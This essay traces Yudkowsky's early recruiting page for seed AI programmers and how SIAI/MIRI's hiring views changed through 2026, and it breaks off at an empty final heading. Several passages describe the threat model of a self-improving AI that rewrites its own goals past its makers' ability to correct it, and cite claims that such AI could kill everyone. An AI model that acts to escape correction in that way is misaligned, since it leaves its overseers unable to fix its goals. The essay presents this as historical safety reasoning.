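# Yudkowsky's "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer" as early alignment career advice

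## What the page was and where to find it

"So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer" is a web page that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote around 2003 for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute hoped to gather a few programmers who would safely build an AI able to improve its own design until it passed human ability. Yudkowsky, the institute's research fellow, used the page to describe who should try to join that team. He admitted in the text that he meant it to put most readers off.

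People were still arguing over this recruiting page years after it was written. Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009) invited outsiders to come and work with the institute. In the discussion that followed, several people said Yudkowsky's page had earlier persuaded them they would be of no use. In *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), the blogger Jeff Kaufman reported that a machine learning researcher had cited the page as a reason to dismiss Yudkowsky. The page is also an early piece of career advice in what later became the field of AI safety, written when the field had almost no jobs.

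### Seed AI and Friendly AI

Yudkowsky said he coined the term "seed AI." In a November 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: seed AI*, he defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. He was already using the term in September 1998, when he announced a long, unfinished design document in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* and gave "The Art of Seed AIs" as one of its alternative titles. The underlying idea dates back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines.

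LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry describes a program that starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites itself over many rounds until it matches or exceeds human reasoning. According to the entry, success depends on creating adequate starting conditions. The programmers therefore have to write a program that can make a first improvement and use each gain to find the next without stalling, but it can start out less capable than they are.

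The same loop creates the safety problem, because a program that can rewrite itself can also rewrite its goals. After enough rounds, its makers may no longer be able to correct it. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for an AI built so that its goals are, and stay, good for people. Such an AI was supposed to share the human moral frame of reference and improve within it, perhaps past the people who built it, rather than follow a fixed list of rules. Yudkowsky used Gandhi as his example in a 2004 interview that Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, ran in its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*. Someone who can recognize Gandhi as an ideal already shares a moral frame of reference with him, and so can improve toward him.

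By 2004 the institute had made this a condition of its own work. Emerson wrote that the institute would not begin a project with major potential for existential risk until someone had proven that the net result would be positive for all of humanity. That is a very strict requirement for a software project, and it helps to explain why the page demanded so much of programmers.

### From an industry to a private team

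Such a page would have been of little use under the institute's first plan. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky set out a route to what he and others called the Singularity, the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. He wanted the project finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. These were deadlines, and he said they were not the most likely dates. He set them because he feared that nanotechnology (molecular-scale engineering) would make it possible to wipe out the human race, and that only a greater intelligence, created first, could prevent it.

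To move that fast he wanted a great many people. Yudkowsky argued that a true mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic level of funding. His solution was to publish the core of the AI as open-source software, meaning code that anyone may read, use and improve, and then to get an industry to grow up around it. The first products would be modest: AI tools that helped programmers to find bugs and cut the cost of writing software. Companies would adopt them for the savings, volunteers and firms would feed improvements back, and the shared system would climb toward a seed AI. As evidence that the early stages were feasible he pointed to Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done promising work in fields from game-playing to chip design. He thought volunteers would come partly for the cause, since wanting to code an AI and save the world was, he joked,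 part of a true hacker's job description. ("Hacker" here has its older sense of a gifted and devoted programmer.)

The plan centered on a nonprofit that would start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff. Yudkowsky and others founded it in July 2000, but by then he was already changing his mind about the rest of the plan. Two months earlier he had released a new version of his design document, announcing in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He later added a notice to the top of the plan, which he last modified in April 2001, declaring much of it obsolete. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute did not currently intend to work by open source, and that the technical timeline had shrunk to three stages of a seed AI "designed by a private research team." He explained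 that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. If that proved wrong, the old plan would still serve as a fallback.

The estimate of how many people the job needed fell from an industry to a small team in under two years, based on a theory that nobody had tested by building anything. The page depends on that revision, because a team of a few people has to worry about each one, while a project that hopes for thousands of volunteers can take nearly anyone and discard the bad code.

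Yudkowsky explained the case for a closed team in July 2001, when a correspondent suggested putting ten or twenty part-time volunteers to work on a public code-hosting site. In *Re: question for the singularity institute people* (2001), he gave three reasons why open source suited other projects better. First, open source works best when developers already understand what they are building, as with Linux, which was not the first system of its kind. Second, it needs running code impressive enough to attract people, and a general intelligence might take an enormous amount of work before it could do anything. Third, it suits loosely coordinated contributors, while an AI in its early phases would probably need "a very tightly knit team."

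His correspondent replied that a good enough design could be split into parts and handed out. In his second reply (2001), Yudkowsky conceded only that a loosely associated programmer, perhaps a part-time volunteer, could take on a part of the system that had a clean boundary, though still inside a closed project. For the rest he expected to need "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team." The page later made the same division, with a limited number of places for strong programmers on the separable tasks.

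Not everyone who followed the institute's work accepted the reasoning. By September 2005 some of them had a mailing list called "seedaiwannabees," and Justin Corwin brought one of its arguments to SL4, the list where the institute's supporters talked, in a message titled *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees* (2005). Michael Wilson had written that general AI was extremely difficult to explain and did not split well into modules, so the first one might well be the work of a single brilliant architect with some implementers. Corwin thought this a romantic idea without evidence. He argued that Google's founders had not designed the cluster architecture or the file system their search engine came to rely on, and that a lone designer gets stuck or makes conceptual mistakes no one else can catch. He did not want a large research center either. The two men disagreed about how small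 the group should be, and neither returned to the 1999 idea of an open industry.

### Flare

Before the institute tried to hire programmers for the AI itself, it set out to develop Flare, a new programming language for them to write it in. It launched the project in July 2001, with Dmitriy Myshkin as project manager and Yudkowsky responsible for specifications and architecture. The Flare Project home page lists three more engineers.

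The institute called Flare a proposal for the first "annotative" programming language in its project overview (2001). Dialects of Lisp, an older language that AI researchers had long favored, represent both programs and their data as lists. Flare would store both, and ideally the state of the running program too, as XML, a text format that wraps each item in labeled tags. Since tags can be added to an XML element without breaking what is already there, both programmers and programs could attach new information to any piece of code or data. Flare appealed for seed AI because programs could do this themselves. Yudkowsky told KurzweilAI, in *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), that the language would let the AI examine and tinker with its own source code.

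In *Goals of Flare* (2001), the institute predicted that Flare, a programming language that then existed only as a design, would solve problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language." Yudkowsky later told candidates on the recruiting page that they would probably work in Java, a mainstream commercial language. In 2009 he explained that he had wanted a fast, thoroughly tested language that could run on many processors at once and, above all, was not C++. He also laughed at his old assumption that the coding would begin within a few years.

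### The institute that was hiring

The team existed mostly as a plan. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, from November 2002, Yudkowsky asked supporters for money to keep his own post going and signed himself "(Still a) Research Fellow." He cited progress in building a movement and some advance theory of Friendly AI.

Eighteen months later, finding developers had become a top priority, although the institute was not much richer. The donors Emerson thanked for March and April 2004 had given roughly $9,000 in total, and he was looking for others to match a $10,000 appeal toward what he called a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. In the same bulletin, he announced that the institute aimed to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the range of mental work that people can. He wrote that the design framework was nearly complete, but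 that much work remained on the theory of Friendliness. The development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. Emerson asked anyone who thought they might be suitable, or knew someone who might be, to read "Team member requirements" and then consider getting in touch. That link led to "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer."

At least in the spring of 2004, the page was the practical starting point for people who wanted to join the project, because the institute's director was sending applicants there. Some later readers took it for the young Yudkowsky's private musings.

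### When Yudkowsky wrote it

Kaufman dates the page to 2003, when Yudkowsky was 24. A commenter in the December 2009 discussion put it at about 2002. Yudkowsky replied "yup," but they were discussing whether Java had been a sensible choice at the time, so his reply is weak evidence for the year.

The page existed by May 18, 2004, when Emerson linked to it in his bulletin. The earliest date is less certain. Kaufman places the page after the attempt at Flare, which began in July 2001, and the mention of Java fits that order. Both proposed years fall within this range, and both could be right, because the page was on a wiki, where an author can post a draft one year and revise it the next. Without the wiki's revision history, the page can't be dated more precisely than "around 2003."

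### Copies

The address in Emerson's bulletin belongs to the wiki of the SL4 mailing list, where the page's title is written as one word, SoYouWantToBeASeedAIProgrammer. In December 2026, attempts to open a copy on the wiki, the institute's old website, the Accelerating Future site and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine all failed because of problems at the searcher's end, so the copies may still exist. At least one was available in July 2017, when Yudkowsky skimmed the text at Kaufman's request. He told Kaufman that he regarded it roughly as a scientist regards an old paper, as something he would not say now, but that this was different from retracting it.

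The best place to start looking for the full text is the page's wiki address in the Wayback Machine. The capture date is worth recording because other people may have edited the page later, so captures may differ. Yudkowsky himself probably did not edit it often, since he said in 2009 that it needed updating and that he had not looked at it in a long while.

Without a dated capture, the page's wording is known only from Kaufman and the readers who commented on it. Kaufman quotes three passages, totaling a little over two hundred words. One describes the places for outstanding programmers and names Java, another is a joke at the expense of AI doctorates, and in the last Yudkowsky explains that he was scaring people away on purpose. Kaufman chose them to show the tone that had led a researcher to call Yudkowsky a crank, so they are probably sharper than the page as a whole.

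The extracts also show what is missing. The passage about programmers opens with "First," which implies at least one other class of work, presumably the core AI research, but Kaufman does not quote what Yudkowsky required for that. The passage also mentions some basics of cognitive science "as described below," so the page included a reading list or syllabus, which Kaufman does not quote either. The extracts also omit the part that bore most directly on whether a reader applied. Readers in 2009 remembered several pages on how good a candidate would have to be, and a suggestion that people who fell short could give money.

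## What the page asked of a programmer, and why

Kaufman's extracts and the memories of other readers agree on the page's broad outline. Yudkowsky wanted a very small core team to design and build the AI. He expected to have places for a few more excellent programmers, on tasks that required no deep understanding of AI. Others who wanted to help could give money.

### The core team

The requirements for the core team are known mainly from what readers remembered years later. In December 2009, in the discussion of Salamon's call for Visiting Fellows, one reader recalled the gist as being that a successful Friendly AI programmer would have to be so good that the best programmers on the planet might fall short. Another said the page always brought to mind Reid Barton, the first student to win four gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and supposed that Barton was well above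 the minimum Yudkowsky had meant to convey.

Yudkowsky replied to some of these comments, saying that the page was for people who wanted to be "on the Final Programming Team of the End of the World," not for everyone who might work for the institute. When someone else asked why the institute didn't recruit from Google, Intel, IBM or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, he replied that those places were not nearly high-end enough. He wanted olympiad competitors, other young superstars, and older superstars with experience. He said the professional skills he needed did not exist, so he looked for proof of talent and of how fast a person could learn. He was writing about six years after the page, but the same reasoning would explain its emphasis on sheer ability, since experience in a related job is a weaker guide than usual when nobody has done the job itself.

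Applicants needed more than ability. When Emerson sent people to the page in 2004, he asked for "Singularitarians," people committed to bringing about the Singularity, who also had expertise in software engineering and cognitive science. On the page, Yudkowsky referred to "a sharp sense of Singularity ethics." The surviving text doesn't define this, but he presumably meant an understanding of what people owe everyone else when they start a project that could decide everyone's future. The institute's later plan, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, likewise called for people who were trustworthy and altruistic as well as capable.

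Cognitive science mattered because Yudkowsky's design drew on it. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described general intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialized processes that depend on one another. His general approach came from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, evolutionary psychologists who explain the human mind as a collection of specialized mechanisms produced by natural selection. He described general intelligence at five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Only the lowest level is programming in the ordinary sense, so someone who knew nothing but programming would be unprepared for the other four.

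### Places for "nongeniuses"

The longest extract in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* concerns programmers outside the core team. Yudkowsky wrote that some tasks could be "easily modularized away from deep AI issues," meaning a programmer would need to know only what goes in and what should come out. He thought any decent "True Hacker" should be able to understand and do such a task. He would choose these people for programming ability, experience and "sustained reliable output." Basic cognitive science might help them, but he did not insist on it.

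The number of places depended on how many tasks the team could separate from the rest, which Yudkowsky did not yet know, and not on how many good programmers applied. He could therefore think any decent True Hacker capable of the work and still warn that competition for it would be very tight. "Nongeniuses" is an unkind name for the best programmers the institute could find, but any software company would recognize the standard, and an applicant could meet it with a record of finished work.

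In 2004 the institute did have some use for people who were neither donors nor programmers. In the same bulletin that linked to the page, Emerson also appealed for website designers, promoters and writers to work on a campaign timed to the release of the film *I, Robot*. The campaign would argue that Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics were no real solution to building a moral AI. The page did not mention this work, and one reader complained in 2009 that the page gave the impression that the institute wanted only donors and programmers.

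### The trouble with Java

The passage on True Hackers also contains the sentence that readers in 2009 found most ridiculous. Yudkowsky wrote that the team would "probably, but not definitely, end up working in Java." One reader expected nightmares about the planet's best programmers failing to build a Friendly AI because they had used Java. Another thought it sounded like a plan for a time machine that included, in all seriousness, buying the parts at Target, the American discount chain.

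Some of the absurdity comes from combining two passages about different groups. Yudkowsky demanded genius of the core team, but in Kaufman's extract the remark about Java appears among the requirements for the other programmers, who could reasonably want to know what language they would use. This may not entirely excuse the remark, since one reader noticed that the page mentioned Java twice.

In 2009, Yudkowsky gave practical reasons for having settled for a mainstream language. Besides speed and thorough testing, he had wanted a "tight sandbox," an environment that keeps a program from interfering with the rest of the computer. He knew of better-designed languages, but no large companies were putting the same effort into making them work on many processors at once. He had also expected the finished program to be much larger than he later thought necessary. His choice was arguably more realistic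 than the earlier attempt at Flare.

Others in the discussion suggested that a team of geniuses could simply write its own programming language. The usual objection is that a private language cuts a project off from other developers, but one participant replied that being cut off from the inferior ones was half the benefit.

By then Yudkowsky no longer thought the choice of programming language mattered much. He said anyone who could write an AI at all could write the code parts in C, "because AI is not a coding problem." C is an older, less protective language, and one participant worried that a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, might overwrite the AI's highest goal. Someone else replied that proving there were no such bugs would be trivial compared with the other proofs a Friendly AI would need.

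Yudkowsky's remark casts more doubt on the page's title than on its sentence about Java. Elsewhere in the same discussion, he said that the first step was knowing which code to write, and that he could not yet write a Friendly AI himself. If so, the institute lacked theorists in 2003, and programming skill was a secondary qualification for the core team.

### Doctorates

Yudkowsky's joke about doctorates fits this view of the problem. He wrote that he was "tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be negatively useful," but that he would not hold someone's reckless youth against them, so having the degree need not leave a person "permanently disqualified."

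Taken literally, "negatively useful" means that the training makes a candidate worse. Kaufman's extract doesn't include a reason, but Yudkowsky suggested one five years later in *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008). He described meeting the head of a funded AGI project inside a major corporation, who had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, many more years of experience and a great deal of computing power. Yudkowsky complained that this man, like nearly everyone in the field, was rushing to write code without waiting for a theory precise enough to permit stable self-improvement. If a doctorate teaches people to get programs running and publish the results, a graduate might have to unlearn that habit before joining a project meant to begin with theory.

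This matters, but it doesn't justify treating a doctorate as a bad sign. In the same essay, Yudkowsky ranked John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, and Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, well above the typical researcher at an AGI conference. Both were leading figures in the mainstream field he had mocked on the page. The joke is probably weak evidence of whom he would have hired, but it gave readers with doctorates reason to expect a poor welcome.

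### Scaring people away

Yudkowsky told readers that he had written much of the page "for the express purpose of scaring people away," but that it was true to the best of his knowledge. He said the people who would end up with the jobs did not need to read it all, because for them "a hint was enough to fill in the rest of the pattern."

On this account the page worked as a filter. Someone suited to the core team would already have seen from the nature of the project that it needed extraordinary people, so reading this would not shock them. Frightening everyone else away would do the institute no harm and would save it the work of rejecting them one by one, which was useful to an organization struggling to pay a single researcher.

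Yudkowsky did meet the kind of person he hoped to discourage. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* he recalled a pleasant man who was eager to start on Friendly AI, and he had trouble explaining to the man that there was no hope. The man answered that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would not have much luck finding anyone to help.

Still, the reasoning has a gap. Yudkowsky's claim about the hint covers working out what a job demands, but not judging whether one can do it. A reader might fill in the whole pattern from a hint and still conclude that the job was for somebody else.

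### Why an empty place could be better than a weak programmer

None of the surviving passages contains the full case for such a high standard. It has to be pieced together from the page and from other things Yudkowsky and the institute wrote between 2001 and 2008. In its strongest form it goes roughly like this:

1. A serious error in a self-improving AI may be impossible to correct.
2. The central part of the design does not divide into pieces that people can build independently.
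3. Everyone who works on the central part must therefore understand the whole of it.
4. Someone who does not understand the whole may introduce a serious error that nobody notices in time.
5. A few sufficiently good people are enough to do the work.
6. So a weak member of the core team costs more than an empty place.
7. Most people who want to join are not good enough, and they cannot tell.
8. So the institute should discourage applicants as well as choose carefully among them.

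What survives of the page directly supports only two of these steps. Yudkowsky set aside tasks that were separable from "deep AI issues," which implied the second premise, that the rest were not separable. He also admitted that he was scaring people away, which puts the last line into practice. The other steps come from elsewhere or have to be inferred.

In 2004, Emerson announced the institute's policy of not starting until someone had proven the outcome good. That policy makes sense only if a bad outcome would be permanent. Yudkowsky made the same point in *Above-Average AI Scientists*, where he wrote of initial conditions whose consequences would continue until the stars had burned down to cold iron, and perhaps forever. A company that ships a faulty program can ship a corrected one the following week, but the makers of a seed AI might not get that chance.

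The evidence that Yudkowsky doubted the design could be divided comes from emails of July 2001. When his correspondent suggested partitioning it, he replied that coding "a living mind" was likely to be more complicated than that, and that "the problem will expand as we try to solve it."

That expectation matters because partitioning works when the designers can fix the boundaries in advance. If every attempt to build a part reveals something new about the problem, the boundaries keep moving, and whoever is building the part runs into trouble first. That person has to understand the other parts well enough to recognize that the fault lies in the overall design. For example, using the levels from Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, a programmer working on how the AI stores concepts would need a method that suits both what the senses supply from below and what thoughts must do with the concepts above. A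 shortcut that looks harmless at one level could remove something that another level needs.

Yudkowsky credited his change of mind about open source to reading Eric S. Raymond, one of its best-known advocates. He was still willing to consider it for tools that other people could use. The emails give a plausible reason to expect that a mind would be hard to partition, but they are predictions, and he had not yet tried to build one.

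In the emails, Yudkowsky asked for deep understanding from everyone. He did not say that adding a person without it would be worse than adding nobody. That is an inference, and some invented numbers show how it could be true. Suppose a team of five has a 20 percent chance of finishing an AI, and a finished AI has a 10 percent chance of a fatal flaw. The chance of a good result is 18 percent and the chance of a disaster is 2 percent. A sixth programmer speeds up the work, which raises the chance of finishing to 22 percent, but their misunderstandings raise the chance of a fatal flaw to 25 percent. The team is now more productive, but the chance of a good result has fallen to 16.5 percent and the chance of a disaster has risen to 5.5 percent. In most jobs this doesn't happen, because colleagues find the mistakes and fix them.

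**A few people are enough.** Leaving a position empty does little harm only if the project can succeed without filling it. If a seed AI needed two hundred people, refusing all but five would guarantee failure. Yudkowsky had believed since about 2000 that a small private team might be able to build one. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he also held that a well-designed mind would need so little data that a small pool of "programmer-teachers," and later a large store of electronic data, could supply it. Even if the AI could learn this way, it doesn't follow that a handful of people could write it.

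Some applicants cannot tell that they lack the required ability. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky wrote, "It's hard to distinguish the grades above your own," and asked whether the best physicist of ancient Greece could have visualized Newton. The chemist could not see what ability he lacked because seeing it would have taken some of that ability.

Yudkowsky thought that AGI in particular attracted people who failed to understand how difficult it was. In the early days, a researcher like McCarthy would attempt general intelligence because nobody knew it was difficult. By 2008, Yudkowsky argued, researchers of that caliber knew what they could and could not do, and they went into mainstream AI instead and succeeded there. His gentlest example was the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who at 12 set out to write a program that would pass for human in conversation and obey Asimov's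 laws. Aaronson finished the user interface and got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question.

The corporate project head turned out over lunch to be a creationist. Yudkowsky thought someone who rejected evolution could not understand thinking well enough to build a mind, so he took this as proof that people could start an AGI project without passing any test.

The evidence for all this is thin, consisting of impressions from a few conferences, a look at researchers' websites and some anecdotes. Yudkowsky acknowledged that only an observer who is good enough to see the difference can compare people by eye, so his ranking is difficult for anyone else to check. He faces the same limit as a founder. If he can't easily judge people above his own level, he will have trouble identifying the recruits he most needs, which may be one reason he later looked to olympiad results.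 To his credit, he counted his younger self among the misled, writing that he had compared himself with other people who announced that they would build AGI and "ended up way too impressed with myself."

In the comments under the essay, a reader named James objected that most innovation comes from gradual improvement, and that for such work fifty people just clever enough for a master's in chemistry are worth far more than one person with Yudkowsky's IQ. He expected AGI to grow out of small, continuous improvements to services such as Google's search engine. In the replies, one reader doubted that a fiftyfold difference in productivity between the weakest and strongest programmers would be surprising when the task is to invent new techniques. The replies also included the argument that four geniuses with two hundred passable assistants would do better than six geniuses alone. On the page,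 Yudkowsky had planned a similar division of labor, but with far fewer assistants.

Yudkowsky had already granted part of James's case in the essay. He thought a crowd of ordinary researchers, sharing their lucky successes, might well produce an AI. Natural selection had produced human intelligence that way, and he considered even an average engineer far more capable than natural selection. But he expected the crowd to control the result only about as precisely as natural selection had controlled human beings. His strict standard was for people who would build an AI and also know what its goals would be.

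## How the advice changed after 2008

### "I'm not ready to write code"

Within a week of ranking the world's AI scientists, Yudkowsky published *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), an essay about his own failure to meet the standard. He described looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluding that, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed him and everyone else. He dated this realization to late 2002, about when he wrote the page, and said he knew at once that he had to stop and admit he did not yet know how to do the job.

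Yudkowsky explained that people in AGI find it very hard to say that they aren't ready to write the code. They are interested in running code, and they may give some credit to someone who claims to be ready to write it once the funding arrives. If you say you aren't ready, "your status drops like a depleted uranium balloon." Nobody had a name for continuing to aim at an AGI while finding out what one still needed to know.

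Yudkowsky gave up his old argument for hurrying, that a less careful project would otherwise build AI first. Being the best project available was no help if it was still going to fail. He wrote that only a different rule could have saved his younger self: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought this was risky. He replied that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the work to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so Yudkowsky was unlikely to finish first. Another reader answered that finishing sooner was pointless if nobody knew the plan was good. On Legg's view, a safety project still needed people who could build things, whereas Yudkowsky needed people who could work out what was missing from the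 theory and would put up with low standing while they did it.

If Yudkowsky remembered correctly, he had already known for more than a year that he was not ready when the institute sent would-be developers to the page in 2004. He may have expected the delay to be short, or a change he later remembered as sudden may have taken a while to affect the institute's plans.

### Letting the institute say no

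By December 2009 the institute had work for people who would never work on the AI itself. That summer, fifteen readers of LessWrong, the discussion site built around Yudkowsky's essays, had shared a house in Santa Clara, California, and worked on the institute's projects. Salamon now invited visitors all year. They could research decision theory and other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI," or write academic papers on questions such as how quickly an AI might improve. They could also edit a forecasting website, tidy the LessWrong wiki or make popular videos. The institute covered room and board, and airfare for those who needed it, but paid no stipend.

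She asked for the ability to get things done, a serious effort to be rational, and a passion for reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its whole future). Her long list of optional extras included "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy", management experience, a legal background, sociability, reliability at mundane tasks, and programming, by which she specified she meant software other than AI.

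Salamon then wrote that more than one brilliant, capable person had failed to contact the institute because they doubted they were "good enough," and that "that kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it." She urged people with such doubts to write anyway and "let us be the one to say 'no'," because an extra application takes only a moment to glance at, while a capable applicant who never writes is a serious loss.

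This reverses the page's policy on who should reject candidates, but it doesn't contradict the page's argument, which was about mistakes that nobody could correct. A weak visiting fellow might write a dull wiki article, but someone else could quickly fix it. Once the institute had harmless work to offer, it could risk misjudging people.

Yudkowsky drew much the same line when he limited the page to the final programming team. In the discussion under the call, he added that Salamon and the people associated with the institute's president, Michael Vassar, were more effective at cooperating than he was, and that he could work with a much narrower range of people than they could. The theoretical arguments for a small team did not depend on this, but it suggests that the page was strict partly because of who would be running the team.

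The new approach also applied to people with no track record. An 18-year-old who had recently dropped out of high school asked in the comments which skills would make him useful in a few years. Salamon told him to email her, and advised other readers to practice weighing evidence fairly, to learn mathematics, physics, programming or perhaps analytic philosophy, to get better with people, and to learn to finish things. She thought programming might be the most useful of the four subjects, because it could also earn money.

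She repeated the invitation in spring 2010 in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, which offered stays of a week to three months. She told readers "Don't be intimidated" and encouraged them to err on the side of applying.

### Mathematicians instead of programmers

The core team had not gone away. In June 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, returned to it in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*. He wanted what he called "superhero mathematicians," and listed six main criteria:

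1. They should be highly intelligent and especially good at mathematics, probably at the level of medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because the team would have to create a lot of new mathematics.
2. They should be trustworthy, because most of the work would concern the design of AI systems and would be more dangerous in the hands of people who cared less about safety.
3. They should be altruistic, because the fate of humanity might be in their hands.
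4. They should be hard-working and determined.
5. They should be deeply committed to reducing AI risk, so that a hedge fund or Google could not hire them away with everything they knew.
6. They should be unusually rational, partly to avoid philosophical confusion and partly to hold the group together.

Muehlhauser admitted that the number of people on Earth who qualified "may be very close to 0," so the institute would have to train people to qualify. He thought mathematical ability was the hardest of the six qualifications to change, so his process began by finding people who already had it. The institute would teach them about AI risk and rationality, concentrate on the few who became deeply committed, and choose the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined among them. It would then try them out for three months and keep the best.

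Muehlhauser's standard was as extreme as the page's, and most people who entered his process would still have been turned away. But while the page left candidates to judge themselves from a description, Muehlhauser proposed that the institute seek them out, teach them what they lacked and watch them work before deciding. People who underrated their own ability would have a better chance under his plan, provided the institute found them.

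His plan also replaced the programmers. The institute now regarded most of the open problems in Friendly AI as philosophy that somebody had to turn into mathematics before there would be much to program. His plan has no equivalent of the page's roles for strong programmers working on separable tasks.

One commenter pointed out that the criteria might conflict. A highly rational person would be uncertain about morality and ready to stop working on AI risk if better evidence came along, so unshakable commitment could be a bad sign. The commenter also noticed that the institute seemed to want one philosophical thinker like Yudkowsky and a team of mathematicians, and asked who would catch the philosopher's mistakes. If the institute couldn't recruit a second such thinker, the commenter argued, that was reason enough not to build the team. The objection is especially strong by the page's own standards,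 since Yudkowsky had originally wanted everyone on the team to understand the whole design.

Muehlhauser did not think it was obvious that the institute should host such a team. He argued that building toward one was worthwhile either way, because the institute would become better run and the people it found would be useful elsewhere.

### What could be handed to other people

In October 2013 the institute, by then renamed MIRI, met three outsiders to discuss its strategy: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, computer science graduate student Jacob Steinhardt, and biophysics postdoctoral researcher Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is an edited transcript of the meeting.

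Yudkowsky said that civilization wasn't handling the problem of AI friendliness, so the mission was to "just go do it." The strategy was to bring together people who could map out all the theoretical problems between the present and a Friendly AI, and to find the money to pay them. The final project no longer had to happen "in MIRI's basement," but safety had to be a concern in it from the start, because he doubted that anyone could add Friendliness to an AI designed without it.

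MIRI now looked for these people through research workshops. A workshop in November 2012 had led to work on probability and logic that Paul Christiano was still developing and presenting a year later. Muehlhauser hoped technical problems would attract stronger thinkers than strategy did, and said he wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" working on both. Steinhardt thought this was oversimplified because people have different skills, and he wasn't sure mathematicians had the best ones for the job.

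The sharpest disagreement about talent was over ordinary academics. According to MIRI's published summary (2014), Yudkowsky had observed that novices in Friendly AI did not seem to ask what could go wrong with their bright ideas. Steinhardt and Karnofsky didn't think this showed much about academics, who behaved differently in better-developed fields. Karnofsky thought academics mainly lacked a willingness to choose their subject by how much good it would do, and that there would be many good researchers if someone could get them to work on the problem anyway.

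Steinhardt and Amodei believed that a description in plain English would be enough to get academics started, since academics are trained to formalize a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky said he treasured people who could do this but would not rely on finding them. He expected that MIRI would need to make a problem precise, until it was 50 or 80 percent solved, before handing it to others.

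This is his 2001 argument against volunteers, applied to mathematics instead of code. He thought most of the work was separating each piece cleanly from the rest. If he was right, academics could contribute only as fast as a few people at MIRI could prepare problems for them.

### The trouble with hiring geniuses

By 2022 Yudkowsky thought the search had failed. *AGI Ruin*, published that year, lists his reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone, and several of them are about talent. He wrote that he had tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse, but that he was still the only person who could have produced the list.

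Yudkowsky gave three reasons why offering proven geniuses from other fields $5 million each to switch wouldn't work. They had usually proved themselves in fields where it soon becomes clear whether a result is good, and they might do less well without that feedback. They had also chosen fields where their genius would be easy to see, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. And they probably lacked the particular ability he was looking for, because it was rare.

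That ability was to notice the lethal difficulties in a plan without anyone else pointing them out. Yudkowsky called it "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery" and said he did not know how to train it into others. He thought a core researcher had to be able to write his list unprompted, not just read it and agree. "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer" had made a similar point more cheerfully when it said that a hint was enough for the right people.

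Yudkowsky's view of credentials changed. In 2009 he told readers that mentioning the mathematical olympiad would help to get his attention. In 2022 he conceded only that very talented people, especially those still in their twenties who were interested and had done the reading, had better odds of contributing than "a random bloke off the street."

Yudkowsky was slightly more hopeful about promising large payments to anyone who produced good work, to be paid afterward. A funder who did this would not have to predict who was talented, which is what the page and Muehlhauser's plan both tried to do. But somebody would still have to recognize the good work, and he had just argued that funders could not do that without him.

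### MIRI recruits for a halt

MIRI has since stopped looking for people to build a superintelligence and now hires people who can help prevent one. In January 2024, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* ranked policy and communications above research. Yudkowsky had begun the public campaign in 2023 with an article in *TIME* that was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*.

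MIRI's fundraising appeal at the end of 2025 described two main teams, one alerting the public to the danger of superintelligence and the other working out how governments could halt its development. MIRI (2025) still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research." It was looking for people with policy experience, writers who could make dense technical ideas readable, competent and self-directed researchers, and effective spokespeople. It expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year, whereas in 2004 it had offered a subsistence salary.

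MIRI's communications team planned to hire two to eight people within three months. Its announcement listed jobs such as social media manager, managing editor and an analyst to track which messages were working. MIRI expected to pay most of them $80,000 to $160,000 a year, and a "stellar" candidate much more. It gave the example of a national media figure who might be worth $500,000.

The governance team also opened a route for people without a long record. In *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (2025), Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and colleagues offered an eight-week fellowship, partly to find full-time hires. The application took about an hour. The following June, MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported gifts of $10 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. MIRI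 said it could now be much more confident about hiring.

Yudkowsky's public tone has changed along with the work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (September 2026), Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Duncan Sabien gave away copies of Yudkowsky and Soares's book about the danger and asked readers to pass them on because "we need all hands on deck." Passing on a book takes much less ability than working on the core team, so the request doesn't show that he has lowered his standard for researchers.

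### Whom the field tells to apply now

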